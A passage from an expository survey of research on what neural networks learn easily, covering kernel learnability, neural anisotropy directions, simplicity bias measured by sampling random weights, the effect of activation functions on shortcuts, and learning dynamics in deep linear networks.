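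Total learnability is fixed, so raising it for some eigenfunctions lowers it for others. If a designer raised the hundred small eigenvalues to 0.1, the second group's learnability at 60 examples would rise only from 50% to 51%, because 60 examples can't determine a hundred functions whatever their eigenvalues are. The first group's would fall from 99% to 91%. Simon, Dickens and colleagues compare this with Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over every possible function. Their version requires only a complete set of eigenfunctions, such as the 110 here, so its consequences can be checked.

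That the learnabilities add up to n is an exact theorem for kernel regression. The formula for each learnability is an approximation that treats the features inside the kernel as independent random variables with a bell-shaped distribution. To test the sum, the group placed ten points on a circle and used each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the task. The learnabilities added up to the number of training points exactly in kernel regression, and approximately in real wide networks with one or four hidden layers. Simon also shows predictions for four functions of true-or-false inputs, which closely matched the performance of trained networks as the number of examples grew.

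None of these numbers settles an ambiguity of the cow-and-grass kind. Learnability describes new inputs from the same source as the training data, and there the two rules count as a single function. The kernel does imply an answer for the cow on the beach. For a wide network whose output starts at zero, it is

f(x) = K(x, D) K(D, D)⁻¹ y

where D is the set of training images, y the list of their labels, and K(x, D) the list of kernel values between the new image and each of them. This is a true forecast, since someone can calculate it without training the network. But it applies to one photograph at a time, and it does not tell the forecaster which property of the photograph was responsible.

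### Forecasts from the statistics of photographs

Applying the learnability formula to real images requires the eigenfunctions, which depend on the data as well as the kernel. A computer can extract them from the kernel values between thousands of pairs of images, but this yields tables of numbers with no description of the functions. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for the eigenfunctions instead.

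They start from the covariance of the data, a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Standard methods turn this table into principal directions, which are patterns such as an overall change in brightness, and a variance γ for each. According to their proposal, the eigenfunctions are close to Hermite polynomials in these directions. With z as an image's position along one direction, scaled to have variance 1, the first three are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. A function can also multiply polynomials in several directions. Its eigenvalue is approximately

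λ = c(d) · γ₁^a₁ · γ₂^a₂ · …

where a₁ is the power to which the function uses the first direction, a₂ the power for the second, and d the sum of the powers. The numbers c(d) come from the kernel, and so from the architecture and initialization. The group calls this the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess at the form of a solution. They prove it for data with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in two limiting cases and treat it as a claim to test everywhere else.

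Suppose c(1) = 1 and c(2) = 0.2, and two directions have variances 0.5 and 0.01. A linear function of the first direction has eigenvalue 0.5, the quadratic function of that direction has eigenvalue 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and a linear function of the second direction has eigenvalue 0.01. A network with this kernel would learn the quadratic function five times faster than the linear function of the second direction. Learning speed therefore depends on how much the data vary in the relevant direction, as well as on the complexity of the formula.

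The tests used three small-image datasets: CIFAR-5m, over five million computer-generated pictures of animals and vehicles; SVHN, over 600,000 photographs of house numbers; and ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The tasks included telling vehicles from animals and odd digits from even ones. In Karkada and colleagues' plots, the predicted error stays close to the measured error as the training set grows. Karkada and colleagues also predicted how many ImageNet-32 examples kernel regression would need to learn various polynomials, and their predictions matched both the measured numbers and the trend.

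The agreement breaks down if the kernel is too narrow, meaning that it falls off too quickly as inputs move apart. For some kernels, including the one for ReLU networks, the data must also vary in many directions. To get a good match for these kernels, the group partly evened out the variances and rescaled each image to the same overall intensity. The data must also be "Gaussian enough", which nobody has defined. The formula worked best on the CIFAR photographs, less well on house numbers and handwritten digits, and worst on a table of mushroom properties, so its predictions were better for the more complicated datasets.

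The method also requires data about the task. The group used 80,000 labeled images to break a task into polynomials, and anyone with that many could simply run the training. The method saves work when comparing many kernels, because one measurement of the task works for all of them.

More basically, the method covers only rotation-invariant kernels, whose values stay the same when all inputs are rotated in the space of pixel values. Such a rotation replaces each pixel with a mixture of all the pixels, which would make a photograph look like static rather than turn it on its side. Fully connected networks have rotation-invariant kernels because their architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbors. Convolutional networks use that information, so their kernels also depend on the inputs' particular directions in pixel space.

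### Patterns that large convolutional networks miss

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, measured how much directions matter with about the easiest classification task there is. They chose a pattern v, a fixed arrangement of light and dark pixels, and generated images as

x = ε y v + w

where y is the label, +1 or −1, ε is the strength of the pattern, and w is random noise in every direction except v. Adding the pattern gives one class and subtracting it gives the other. A classifier only has to multiply the image by v, pixel by pixel, add up the products and look at the sign. In their main experiment the images had 32 by 32 pixels, the pattern had strength 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 in each of the other 1,023 directions. There were 10,000 training images. For v they used wave patterns, from broad bands to fine checks.

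They trained four convolutional designs, from LeNet, a small network of the 1990s, to the very large DenseNet. All except LeNet got nearly every training image right. On new images, their accuracy varied greatly with the pattern, and DenseNet did well on only a few. Logistic regression, which fits a single weight per pixel, beat the large networks. The large networks could have represented the solution, but they fitted the noise in the training images instead.

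Pooling layers were much of the cause. If a layer averages pairs of adjacent pixels, a pattern that alternates between light and dark averages to zero, which erases it. Even when a pattern survives, pooling can weaken it so much that gradient descent takes far longer to find it. Removing all pooling made accuracy roughly equal across patterns. It also gives a network more capacity, so excess capacity can't explain the original failures.

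Testing an architecture on one pattern after another requires a training run for each. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a way to rank patterns without any training. They give the network random initial weights and calculate the slope of its output with respect to each pixel. (The neural tangent kernel uses slopes with respect to weights.) After repeating this for many random initializations, they average the products of the slopes:

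G = average of ∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ

This is a table with an entry for every pair of pixels. Its eigenvectors, sorted from largest eigenvalue to smallest, are the architecture's neural anisotropy directions. On average, adding a faint copy of the first direction to an image changes an untrained network's output the most, and adding the last changes it the least.

The responses of untrained networks help predict those of trained ones partly because few settings of the weights make a network respond strongly to certain patterns. If the average squared slope along a pattern is 0.001, at most one random network in a thousand can have a squared slope of 1 or more. The researchers also derive a bound on how strongly gradient descent pushes the network toward separating two images that differ by a given pattern, and this bound is small along the last directions.

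They then trained networks on the one-pattern task again, using the computed directions as the patterns. Accuracy fell steadily from the first direction to the last. With waves as the patterns, accuracy had not fallen steadily as frequency rose, and the computed directions do not run neatly from coarse to fine. Low frequency is therefore a poor predictor of which patterns these networks learn easily, and the calculation from random weights is a better one. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which do best on real photographs, had the strongest biases toward particular directions.

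The researchers added a faint pattern to every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The pattern gave away the image's class, so a network could learn from either the pattern or the object. They then tested a ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs without the pattern. The network did badly when the pattern had been placed along the first computed directions, so it must have relied on the pattern. With the pattern along the last directions, it did almost as well as if it had been trained without the pattern. The ranking of directions, which is based on the architecture and its initialization, therefore comes close to forecasting which of two rules a network will adopt. However, it predicts only where along the ranking the pattern is easy to pick up, and the added pattern was artificial.

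In another test, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues rewrote every photograph in terms of the computed directions and reversed the order of the directions, so that whatever had been in the first moved to the last. This is a kind of rotation, so it loses no information and would not affect a learner with a rotation-invariant kernel. The convolutional networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images was much lower. Ordinary photographs evidently carry much of their useful information in directions that these architectures favor, and the researchers suggest that this match is the result of years of trial and error by engineers.

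### A circle in the wrong plane

In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) tested networks on a curved boundary between two classes instead of a straight one. They picked two directions in pixel space to define a plane, then placed one class on a small circle in that plane and the other on a larger circle around it. All other directions contained only noise. A fully connected network with a single wide hidden layer learned to separate the circles in any plane, but a ResNet-18, which is much bigger, seldom generalized when they chose the plane at random.

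They explain this with the same table G, now also averaged over random inputs. When both directions of the plane ranked high in G, the ResNet learned the circular boundary with every random initialization they show. When one direction ranked high and the other low, the network missed the second direction and fitted noise instead.

Their theory also brings in the data. For a simple convolutional network with pooling and no nonlinear steps, they prove that as the network gets wider, the initial change in G during training becomes proportional to

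G S G

where S is the covariance of the training data. A direction has a large effect in this product only if the images vary along it and the untrained network responds to it. For a fully connected network G is the same in all directions, so the data alone decide. In experiments with pictures of animals and other things, G did move toward this product early in training for LeNet, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The wider claim, that an architecture's response stays nearly frozen in the low-ranked directions until the end of training, is a conjecture with experimental support.

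To test how this affects generalization, Movahedi and colleagues kept the photographs but replaced their labels. They set each new label by applying a straight cut, a quadratic rule or a sine wave to the image's position along a single direction. All three kinds of network could reach 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images, accuracy fell as the eigenvalue of G S G for the chosen direction got smaller, and it fell sooner for the more complicated rules.

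The experimenters also used artificial images that contained both a simple feature, a straight line, and a more complicated one, a pair of circles. Either feature was enough to get the label right. When the line was in a high-ranked direction, the networks used it and ignored the circles. As the experimenters moved the line to lower-ranked directions, the networks relied increasingly on the circles. So predicting that networks will choose the simpler rule works only if both rules lie in directions to which the architecture responds about equally.

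The practical gain so far is small. A ResNet-18 trained on the 10% of CIFAR-10 images that scored highest under G reached 54.4% accuracy, compared with 52.4% for one trained on a random 10%. The score ignores whether the favored directions in an image are informative about its class, and the researchers expect a better score would take this into account.

### When the features themselves change

The kernel calculation depends on the slopes staying fixed, so the hidden layers must compute nearly the same features at the end of training as at the beginning. In that limit, a network finds a useful combination of the random features it started with and never builds a detector for grass or for cows. Most practical networks change their features, which theorists call rich training, and a kernel computed from the initial weights can't be used to predict the new ones. Simon and colleagues add in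 their 2026 survey that linearized networks often lead to overly pessimistic predictions of how many examples a real network needs.

Linearized networks seem to predict the order in which real networks learn patterns better than they predict the timing. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) compares real networks with their linearized versions on tasks of increasing difficulty. The tasks had the same order of difficulty for both, even though performance differed a great deal, with the real network sometimes doing better and sometimes worse. The paper also finds that kernel theory can account for the neural anisotropy directions.

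Karkada and colleagues measured this difference in timing by training fully connected networks whose features changed, each on a single Hermite polynomial, and counting the steps until the error fell below a threshold. The networks learned the polynomials in the predicted order, both on artificial data and on CIFAR-5m. But the time needed to learn a polynomial with eigenvalue λ was proportional to 1/√λ, whereas the lazy calculation gives 1/λ. A function with eigenvalue 0.01 therefore takes 10 times as long as one with eigenvalue 1, rather than 100 times. When the researchers scaled the network to make its features change even more, the exponent fell from 0.5 to about 0.4, so learning times also depend on this scaling.

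The formulas are also for squared error, whereas most classifiers train on a loss that compares predicted probabilities with the correct label. Simon lists this as a limit of the theory, along with the fact that in 2021 theorists knew the kernel's eigenfunctions only in the simplest cases. The Hermite formula has since partly solved the second problem for fully connected networks, but it does not cover convolution.

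The linearized account may fit fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset) better than it fits training from scratch. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models change almost linearly during fine-tuning. If so, a kernel calculated from the model's weights just before fine-tuning could help predict which patterns it will learn first. But those weights already contain features learned in earlier training, and the untrained network's kernel could not have predicted those features.

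## Do networks prefer simple functions, and simple in what sense?

Besides calculating a kernel, researchers can sample random networks to forecast what a network will learn. They draw many sets of random weights and count how often the resulting networks compute each function. If some functions appear far more often than others, training may also be more likely to produce them. The common functions tend to be simple, at least by the measures researchers have tried.

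### Counting the functions that random weights produce

Choosing weights and biases uniformly at random can make some functions more likely than others, even for a single unit with two inputs. Each input is 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Twelve of them make the unit always output 0, and four make it always output 1. Eleven other functions, such as "both inputs are 1", get one setting each. The remaining three of the 16 possible functions, including "exactly one input is 1", get none.

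In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did the same for functions of seven binary inputs. Those inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns a zero or one to each, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and could represent nearly all of them. They sampled up to ten billion sets of weights. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 r), which gives the most common one a probability of just over 1%. If every function were equally likely, even a sample that large would almost certainly contain no function twice. If this curve holds for all the functions, their probabilities vary by a factor of 10^39. The sample could only detect probabilities down to about 10^−10, so most of that range is an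 extrapolation.

To say how simple the common functions were, the researchers needed a number for each. The natural choice is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the list of answers, but no procedure can compute it in general. They estimated it with Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, starting a new word whenever the text stops being a copy of something earlier. Their estimate is

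K = log₂(128) × (average number of words) = 7 × (average number of words)

where the average is over reading the string forwards and backwards. A list of 128 zeros has K = 7 by definition. A list that alternates between 0 and 1 breaks into three words, "0", "1" and one long copy, so K = 21. Every function that came up often had a low K.

### What the bound proves

This pattern agrees with a bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues took from earlier work on maps of many kinds:

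P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f. The constants a and b depend on the network and on the complexity estimate, but not on f.

The bound follows from a counting argument. Someone who knows the architecture and the weight distribution could, in principle, list all functions from most to least common and identify any function by its place in the list. At most 1,000 functions can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so a function that common is among the first 1,000, and its place takes about ten bits to write down. Its shortest description is then at most roughly ten bits plus the bits needed to describe the architecture. Common functions must therefore have short descriptions, as long as the architecture is easy to describe.

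The argument does not prove that networks are biased, because a network that produced all 2^128 functions equally often would also satisfy the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this, so the evidence for a bias comes from the counting. The bound also does not guarantee that a simple function is common, because it only sets a maximum probability for each function. A randomly drawn function will typically be near its maximum, but some simple functions can be far below theirs.

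Estimating the true complexity by compression is a further approximation. For larger networks, the researchers switched to the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a close neighbor with a different label. They gave a four-layer convolutional network 1,000 small photographs and found that labelings with a low ratio were again more probable.

### Does training follow the same odds?

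Imagine training a network by drawing random weights again and again until a draw gets every training example right. The chance of ending with a function f that fits the training set S is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Two rules that both fit the data keep the ratio they had before training. If a is 1 and both rules are at their ceilings, a rule with a description ten bits shorter is 1,024 times as likely to win. On ambiguous data, this would be a forecast of which rule the network learns.

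P(S) also yields a forecast of accuracy. For this imaginary way of training, a theorem limits the average error ε on new inputs:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(S) by treating the layers as infinitely wide. With 10,000 handwritten digits in two groups, the limit for a convolutional network was 13.4%, which corresponds to a P(S) of roughly 10^−620. Tossing a coin for each label would get them all right with a probability of about 10^−3010. The trained network's error was 2.3%. For small color photographs, the limit was 48.5% and the error was 32.0%. The limits are loose, but they tracked the true errors as the researchers replaced more of the labels with random ones.

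However, these limits depend on the assumed spread of the weights. One choice of spread reversed the order of two datasets for a fully connected network, and using the spread measured in trained networks raised the limits above 50%. A forecaster would have to choose the spread beforehand.

The theorem covers random sampling, but engineers train networks with gradient descent. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a fully connected network on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, stopping once it got every training image right. They repeated this a million times from new random weights and recorded each trained network's answers on 100 new images. They treated those 100 answers as the function, so about 10^30 different functions were consistent with the training set. They then drew a million functions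 from the infinite-width distribution, conditioned on the same training labels.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the outcomes under each method. For most of them, the two probabilities agreed within a factor of ten. Average error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random drawing. The agreement was looser for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews, possibly because those comparisons needed a cruder approximation. The neural tangent kernel matched gradient descent less well, since functions that made up about a third of the gradient-descent outcomes never appeared in samples from it.

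Mingard and colleagues conclude that the main preference is present before training, and that gradient descent makes smaller adjustments. Their data are also consistent with a weaker claim. Errors on different test images were close to independent, so multiplying the error rates of single images gives a good estimate of a function's probability. Much of the agreement between the two methods could then come from the same few images being hard under both. The test images also came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment did not test whether the odds before training predict which of two different rules, such as grass and cow, a network learns.

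### Changing the preference

ReLU networks prefer simple functions about as strongly whatever the scale of their initial weights, which makes it hard to show that the preference causes good generalization. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore used tanh, an activation function that levels off at −1 and 1, because a tanh network's preference for simple functions weakens as its initial weights get larger. They varied the standard deviation of the weights, σ, from 1 to 8 in a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs, and trained it on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations.

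On simple target functions, the network with σ = 1 made far fewer errors on the other 64 inputs than the network with σ = 8. Both did poorly on very complex targets. The σ = 1 network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network usually learned a more complex one.

The σ = 8 network still strongly preferred simple functions in one sense, since its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This preference didn't help because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability near 2^−K, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely in total, which is roughly what the researchers found at σ = 1. If the preference is slightly weaker and the probability falls as 2^(−0.9K), the functions with K = 120 are together about 1,000 times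 as likely as those with K = 20, so the network nearly always produces a complicated function.

Mingard and colleagues also calculated how complex the learned functions would be, without training anything:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) is the share of random networks with complexity K, ε(K) is the error of the most accurate functions at that complexity, and m is the number of training examples. The calculation matched the main trends in networks trained by gradient descent, for three target functions and several training-set sizes. This is good evidence about the mechanism, but the calculation can't be used to make forecasts in practice, because finding ε(K) requires knowing the target function.

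Changing the scale of the initial weights may confound the comparison, because it can change how training proceeds as well as what random networks compute. But the calculation, which involves no training, reproduced the difference between the two settings. In fully connected tanh networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, error again rose with the scale of the weights and with depth, but those networks were too large for the same calculation.

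### Activation functions as a lever

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, asked which parts of an architecture the preference comes from. They gave networks random weights and two inputs, the coordinates of a point, so that each network's output over a grid of points formed a gray picture. They broke each picture into waves and took the average frequency, weighted by the size of each wave:

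C = Σ k · f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k)

where f̃(k) is the size of the wave with frequency k. A picture made of equal waves with frequencies 1 and 9 scores 5. They also scored each picture by the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it and by how well it compressed.

Almost every random ReLU network produced a smooth, simple picture, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. Networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions produced much more complex pictures as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard mean and spread, made complexity almost independent of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together raised complexity, and layer width had no effect. An architecture designed to have no preference between frequencies produced pictures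 that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless for learning.

So not all neural networks prefer simple functions. The same components matter in transformers. An untrained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, tends to generate repetitive sequences of tokens. Replacing its activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex.

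Teney and colleagues also question an explanation from *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, which attributes a ReLU network's good generalization to the simple function it computes at initialization. They took an architecture biased toward simple functions and initialized it with weights that computed a complex one, but training still did not lead to a complex solution. They conclude that the architecture influences both the initial function and the final one, so measuring a network with random weights is useful because it reveals the architecture's bias.

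They then tested networks on a task where a preference for simple functions hurts performance. The input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the answer depends on the remainder when their sum is divided by M. Smaller values of M make the answer alternate faster as the sum grows. A ReLU network solved the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it fit the training examples perfectly and failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once the researchers multiplied the input to each activation function by a suitable constant. With bell-shaped activation functions, the best constant rose as M fell. The theory predicts the direction of this shift but not the best value, which the researchers had to find through training runs. Some activation functions failed at every setting, so a suitable level of complexity was not enough.

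### Shortcuts

The preference for simple functions also does harm when it leads a network to learn a shortcut, such as detecting grass instead of cows. Shah and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets in which a simple and a more complex feature predicted the label equally well, and found that networks could ignore the complex one entirely. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) cites this work as evidence that too much simplicity bias makes networks perform poorly on out-of-distribution inputs and leaves them easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to an image.

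In a 2023 study of shortcuts, Hermann and colleagues distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it). A network may use the more available feature even when another is more predictive. Availability depends partly on the architecture, as Movahedi and colleagues' experiment with a line and circles showed.

Teney and colleagues showed that the activation function can affect which of two such features a network learns. They put a band of color next to each image of a handwritten digit. In training, the target was proportional to both the digit and the color's intensity, so a network could use either. They then tested the networks on one set of images where only the digit predicted the target and another where only the color did. With tanh, sine and bell-shaped activation functions, networks with a small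 multiplying constant computed simple functions before training and relied on color afterward. Networks with an intermediate constant learned the digit best, and those with larger constants learned it less well. The complexity of a network's function, measured before training, was therefore related to which feature the network learned.

For datasets with no planted color band, *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes a warning sign that takes little compute to check. If a very small network does well on a problem that engineers have failed to solve for decades, it has probably found a shortcut, and a larger network may find it too. This check requires training the small network, and it can detect a shortcut but doesn't show which feature is responsible.

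All these arguments depend on agreement about which feature is simpler. Most people would agree that a uniform color is simpler than a handwritten digit, but texture and shape are harder to rank. A small patch is enough to recognize a texture, but an outline takes few numbers to describe, so the ranking depends on how we measure complexity. The claim that networks prefer the simpler feature can be used to predict what a network will learn only if someone has chosen a complexity measure and calculated it for both features before training.

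### How much bias does a task need?

Researchers have tried to measure how far tasks differ in the bias they require. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, define the amount a task needs as

I = −log₂ (fraction of candidate functions that reach the target error)

The candidates in their experiments are already trained, so I measures the information a learner needs beyond the training examples. If one candidate in 1,024 is good enough, the task needs ten bits. For difficult tasks, almost no sampled candidate is good enough, so the researchers fit a curve to the sample's errors and estimate the fraction of good-enough candidates from the curve's tail.

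One pool of candidates came from a very general kernel method, and the other came from training a nine-layer fully connected network repeatedly from different random weights.

| Task | Kernel pool | Neural network pool |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 29 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2,568 bits | 37.6 bits |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,670 bits | 327.3 bits |
| New characters from one example (Omniglot) | 2,857 bits | 1,925.6 bits |

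For handwritten digits, about one trained network in 200 billion would reach the target error by chance, a much larger fraction than in the kernel pool. Simply using a neural network therefore supplies most of the bias this task needs. It supplies much less of the bias needed for Omniglot, where the learner has to relate a new character to a single example. The one-in-200-billion estimate is a risky extrapolation from a sample, and the group's earlier method, which gave only an upper limit, had put the requirement for handwritten digits at about 10^16 bits. The measure also covers only the amount of bias, so two architectures could supply the same number of bits and still learn different rules from ambiguous data.

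The best strength of the preference for simple functions varies even among photographs. Chang and colleagues adjusted the smoothness of the activation functions in CLIP image models, then fine-tuned them. The setting β = 1 is ordinary ReLU, and lower values give smoother functions, which should strengthen simplicity bias. On small everyday photographs, including two test sets from shifted sources, both convolutional models had their best average accuracy at β = 0.7. On pictures from wildlife cameras, the best setting was β = 0.9. The gains on the everyday photographs were small, with a 50-layer ResNet's average rising from 90.7% to 92.1%. The same model also became less resistant to deliberate attacks, and its accuracy under one common attack fell from 41.2% at β = 1 to 26.6% at β = 0.7.

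In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for an activation function. They replaced the fixed curve in a small transformer with one made of adjustable straight segments. They trained the weights on most of the training data and the curve on a held-out part. To avoid fitting the curve to the quirks of one model, they shared it across several models that started from different random weights. They then froze the curve and trained new models from scratch.

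Models with the new curves learned to add four-digit numbers two to three times faster than standard transformers, and they reached a higher test accuracy on nested arithmetic. But a curve found for one of these tasks seldom helped on another and often hurt performance. The main exception was transfer between addition and addition with the digits reversed. On children's stories, the new curves improved next-token accuracy by less than one percentage point at most model sizes, and by about two points in two of the widest models. The curves found on these stories also worked on other text and code datasets, with small differences.

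The standard transformer's preferences therefore suit language better than arithmetic. Activation functions clearly affect what a network learns easily, but this study found the useful curves by searching over data rather than by deriving them theoretically from a description of the task.

### When complexity measures disagree

The main objection to using simplicity bias for forecasts is that different measures of simplicity can rank the same functions differently. Three functions of seven inputs illustrate this. The first outputs 1 only when all seven inputs are 1, the second copies the last input, and the third, parity, outputs 1 when the number of ones is odd. The table compares them by four measures. Average sensitivity is the chance that changing one randomly chosen input changes the output.

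| Function | Lempel-Ziv estimate K | Inputs that matter | Average sensitivity | Critical sample ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs are 1 | 18 | 7 | 2% | 6% |
| Last input is 1 | 21 | 1 | 14% | 100% |
| Odd number of ones | 91 | 7 | 100% | 100% |

Copying is the simplest function if we count the inputs that matter, but "all ones" is the simplest by average sensitivity. If both functions fit the data, these two measures would therefore lead to opposite forecasts about which one a network learns. The critical sample ratio doesn't distinguish copying from parity, because for both functions every input has a neighbor with the opposite answer. One sentence describes parity completely, so its shortest program is short for lists of any length, but the compression estimate doesn't capture this and gives parity a fairly high K.

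Defenders reply that different measures of simplicity usually agree. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula and two kinds of sensitivity, on the functions that their random networks produced. The measures all correlated with one another and with the probability of a network producing the function, though they differed in which regularities they detected. Teney and colleagues also found close correlations among frequency, polynomial order and compressibility.

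This reply works for broad statements. If nearly every measure ranks one large group of functions as simpler than another, we can reasonably expect random ReLU networks to produce the first group more often. It works less well for choosing between two particular rules, because measures that correlate highly across millions of functions can still disagree on many pairs. Teney and colleagues also found that different activation functions produced distinct patterns that none of their complexity scores captured.

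In large models, an effect can appear under one measure and not under another. Chang and colleagues first used an older measure, which blends one photograph into another and records how much the output varies along the way. As they smoothed the activation functions of the 50-layer ResNet, its score stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. They then compared the model's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail, and the ratio rose steadily from 1.59 to 2.42. Fine-tuning can change how this newer ratio ranks architectures. Before fine-tuning, its average over five datasets was about 0.54 for the 101-layer ResNet and 0.47 for the 50-layer one. After both had trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.57 for the 101-layer network and 1.59 for the 50-layer one.

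## Can theory name the features a network will build?

Complexity measures and the initial kernel don't describe the features a network builds during training, such as a detector for horns. Theorists have made the most progress on predicting these features in small networks, where they can follow every weight. For a few tasks, they can now derive what the features will be, and sometimes when each will appear.

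### Why features change

The smallest network that shows the difficulty has two weights, one after the other:

f(x) = a · b · x

The slope of the output with respect to a is b · x, and the slope with respect to b is a · x, so the neural tangent kernel is (a² + b²) · x · x′. Suppose both weights start at 0.032 and the task requires a · b = 4. At the start, a² + b² is 0.002. At the end, both weights are 2 and a² + b² is 8, so the kernel has grown about 4,000-fold and its initial value is useless for calculating how long training will take. Because a larger a makes b change faster, and a larger b makes a change faster, the weights grow slowly for a long time and then quickly.

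In a larger network, this growth favors units that respond to something useful, and those units turn toward the input directions that reduce the error most. This is called rich training. Whether a wide network trains this way depends on how its designers scale the output. For a layer of 10,000 units, the usual rule divides the sum of the units' contributions by 100, the square root of their number. Simon and colleagues explain that dividing by 10,000 instead forces the weights to change much more to fit the data. In the scaling experiment they repeat, a 200-unit network was trained to match the output of a three-unit network. When the experimenters scaled down the larger network's output, its units gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three units, so anyone who knew those directions could have named the features beforehand.

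### Strong correlations first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) calculated this growth in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* for networks with several layers but no activation function. Such a network learns differently from a single layer, although it can compute only what a single layer can, because multiplying by several tables of weights in a row is the same as multiplying by one.

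The calculation starts from a table of how strongly each input goes with each output across the training set. A standard method, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern of inputs v to a pattern of outputs u, and s is its strength. Suppose a network has to learn ten properties of two animals, with one input for "cow" and one for "horse". Eight properties, such as having hooves, are true of both animals. The other two, having horns and mooing, are true only of the cow. With true coded as 1 and false as −1, the table of properties has two modes. One links both animals to the eight shared properties and has strength √(2 × 8) = 4. The other links the difference between the animals to the other two properties and has strength √(2 × 2) = 2.

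Let u now stand for how much of a mode a network with one hidden layer has learned. Then

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ

where t counts passes through the data and τ is 1 divided by the step size. Progress is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because little error remains. The solution is

u(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

with u₀ as the starting value. For a step size of 0.01 and u₀ = 0.001, the network learns the following share of each mode. The last column gives the share for a single layer that starts from zero.

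| Passes through the data | Shared properties (s = 4) | Differences (s = 2) | Either mode, single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0.4% | 39% |
| 100 | 43% | 3% | 63% |
| 150 | 98% | 17% | 78% |
| 200 | 100% | 60% | 86% |
| 250 | 100% | 92% | 92% |

The two-layer network learns that cows and horses both have hooves well before it learns that only cows moo. According to Saxe and colleagues, a mode's learning time is inversely proportional to its strength, apart from a slowly varying logarithm. A single layer learns both modes at the same speed. The architecture therefore causes the stages, while the data determine what the network learns in each one. The architecture also limits how many modes the network can learn. With a single hidden unit, the only stable solution contains just the strongest mode, so the network would learn what cows and horses share and never tell them apart.

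The formula assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the initial weights keep the modes separate. In simulations, linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely. A network with tanh units also did so on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, separate the contributions of data and architecture in one formula. They take a very wide linear network, train it for a single step, and calculate how similar its layer number ℓ now makes each pair of training inputs:

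K(ℓ) = K + (η²/n²) · [ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6] · K y yᵀ K

K is the table of similarities between the raw inputs, y is the list of correct answers, n is the number of examples and η is the step size. The new feature is K y yᵀ K, which depends only on the data. The fraction in brackets depends only on the layer and equals 1, 5 and 14 for the first three, so deeper layers change more, but all layers change in the same direction.

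The new feature can also fail to improve predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin fitted a standard regression method to the features before and after the step. The later features gave better predictions when the inputs varied strongly along a direction related to the answers. When the inputs varied equally in all directions, they proved that no setting could make the later features beat the best-tuned regression on the original ones.

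### Staircases and leaps

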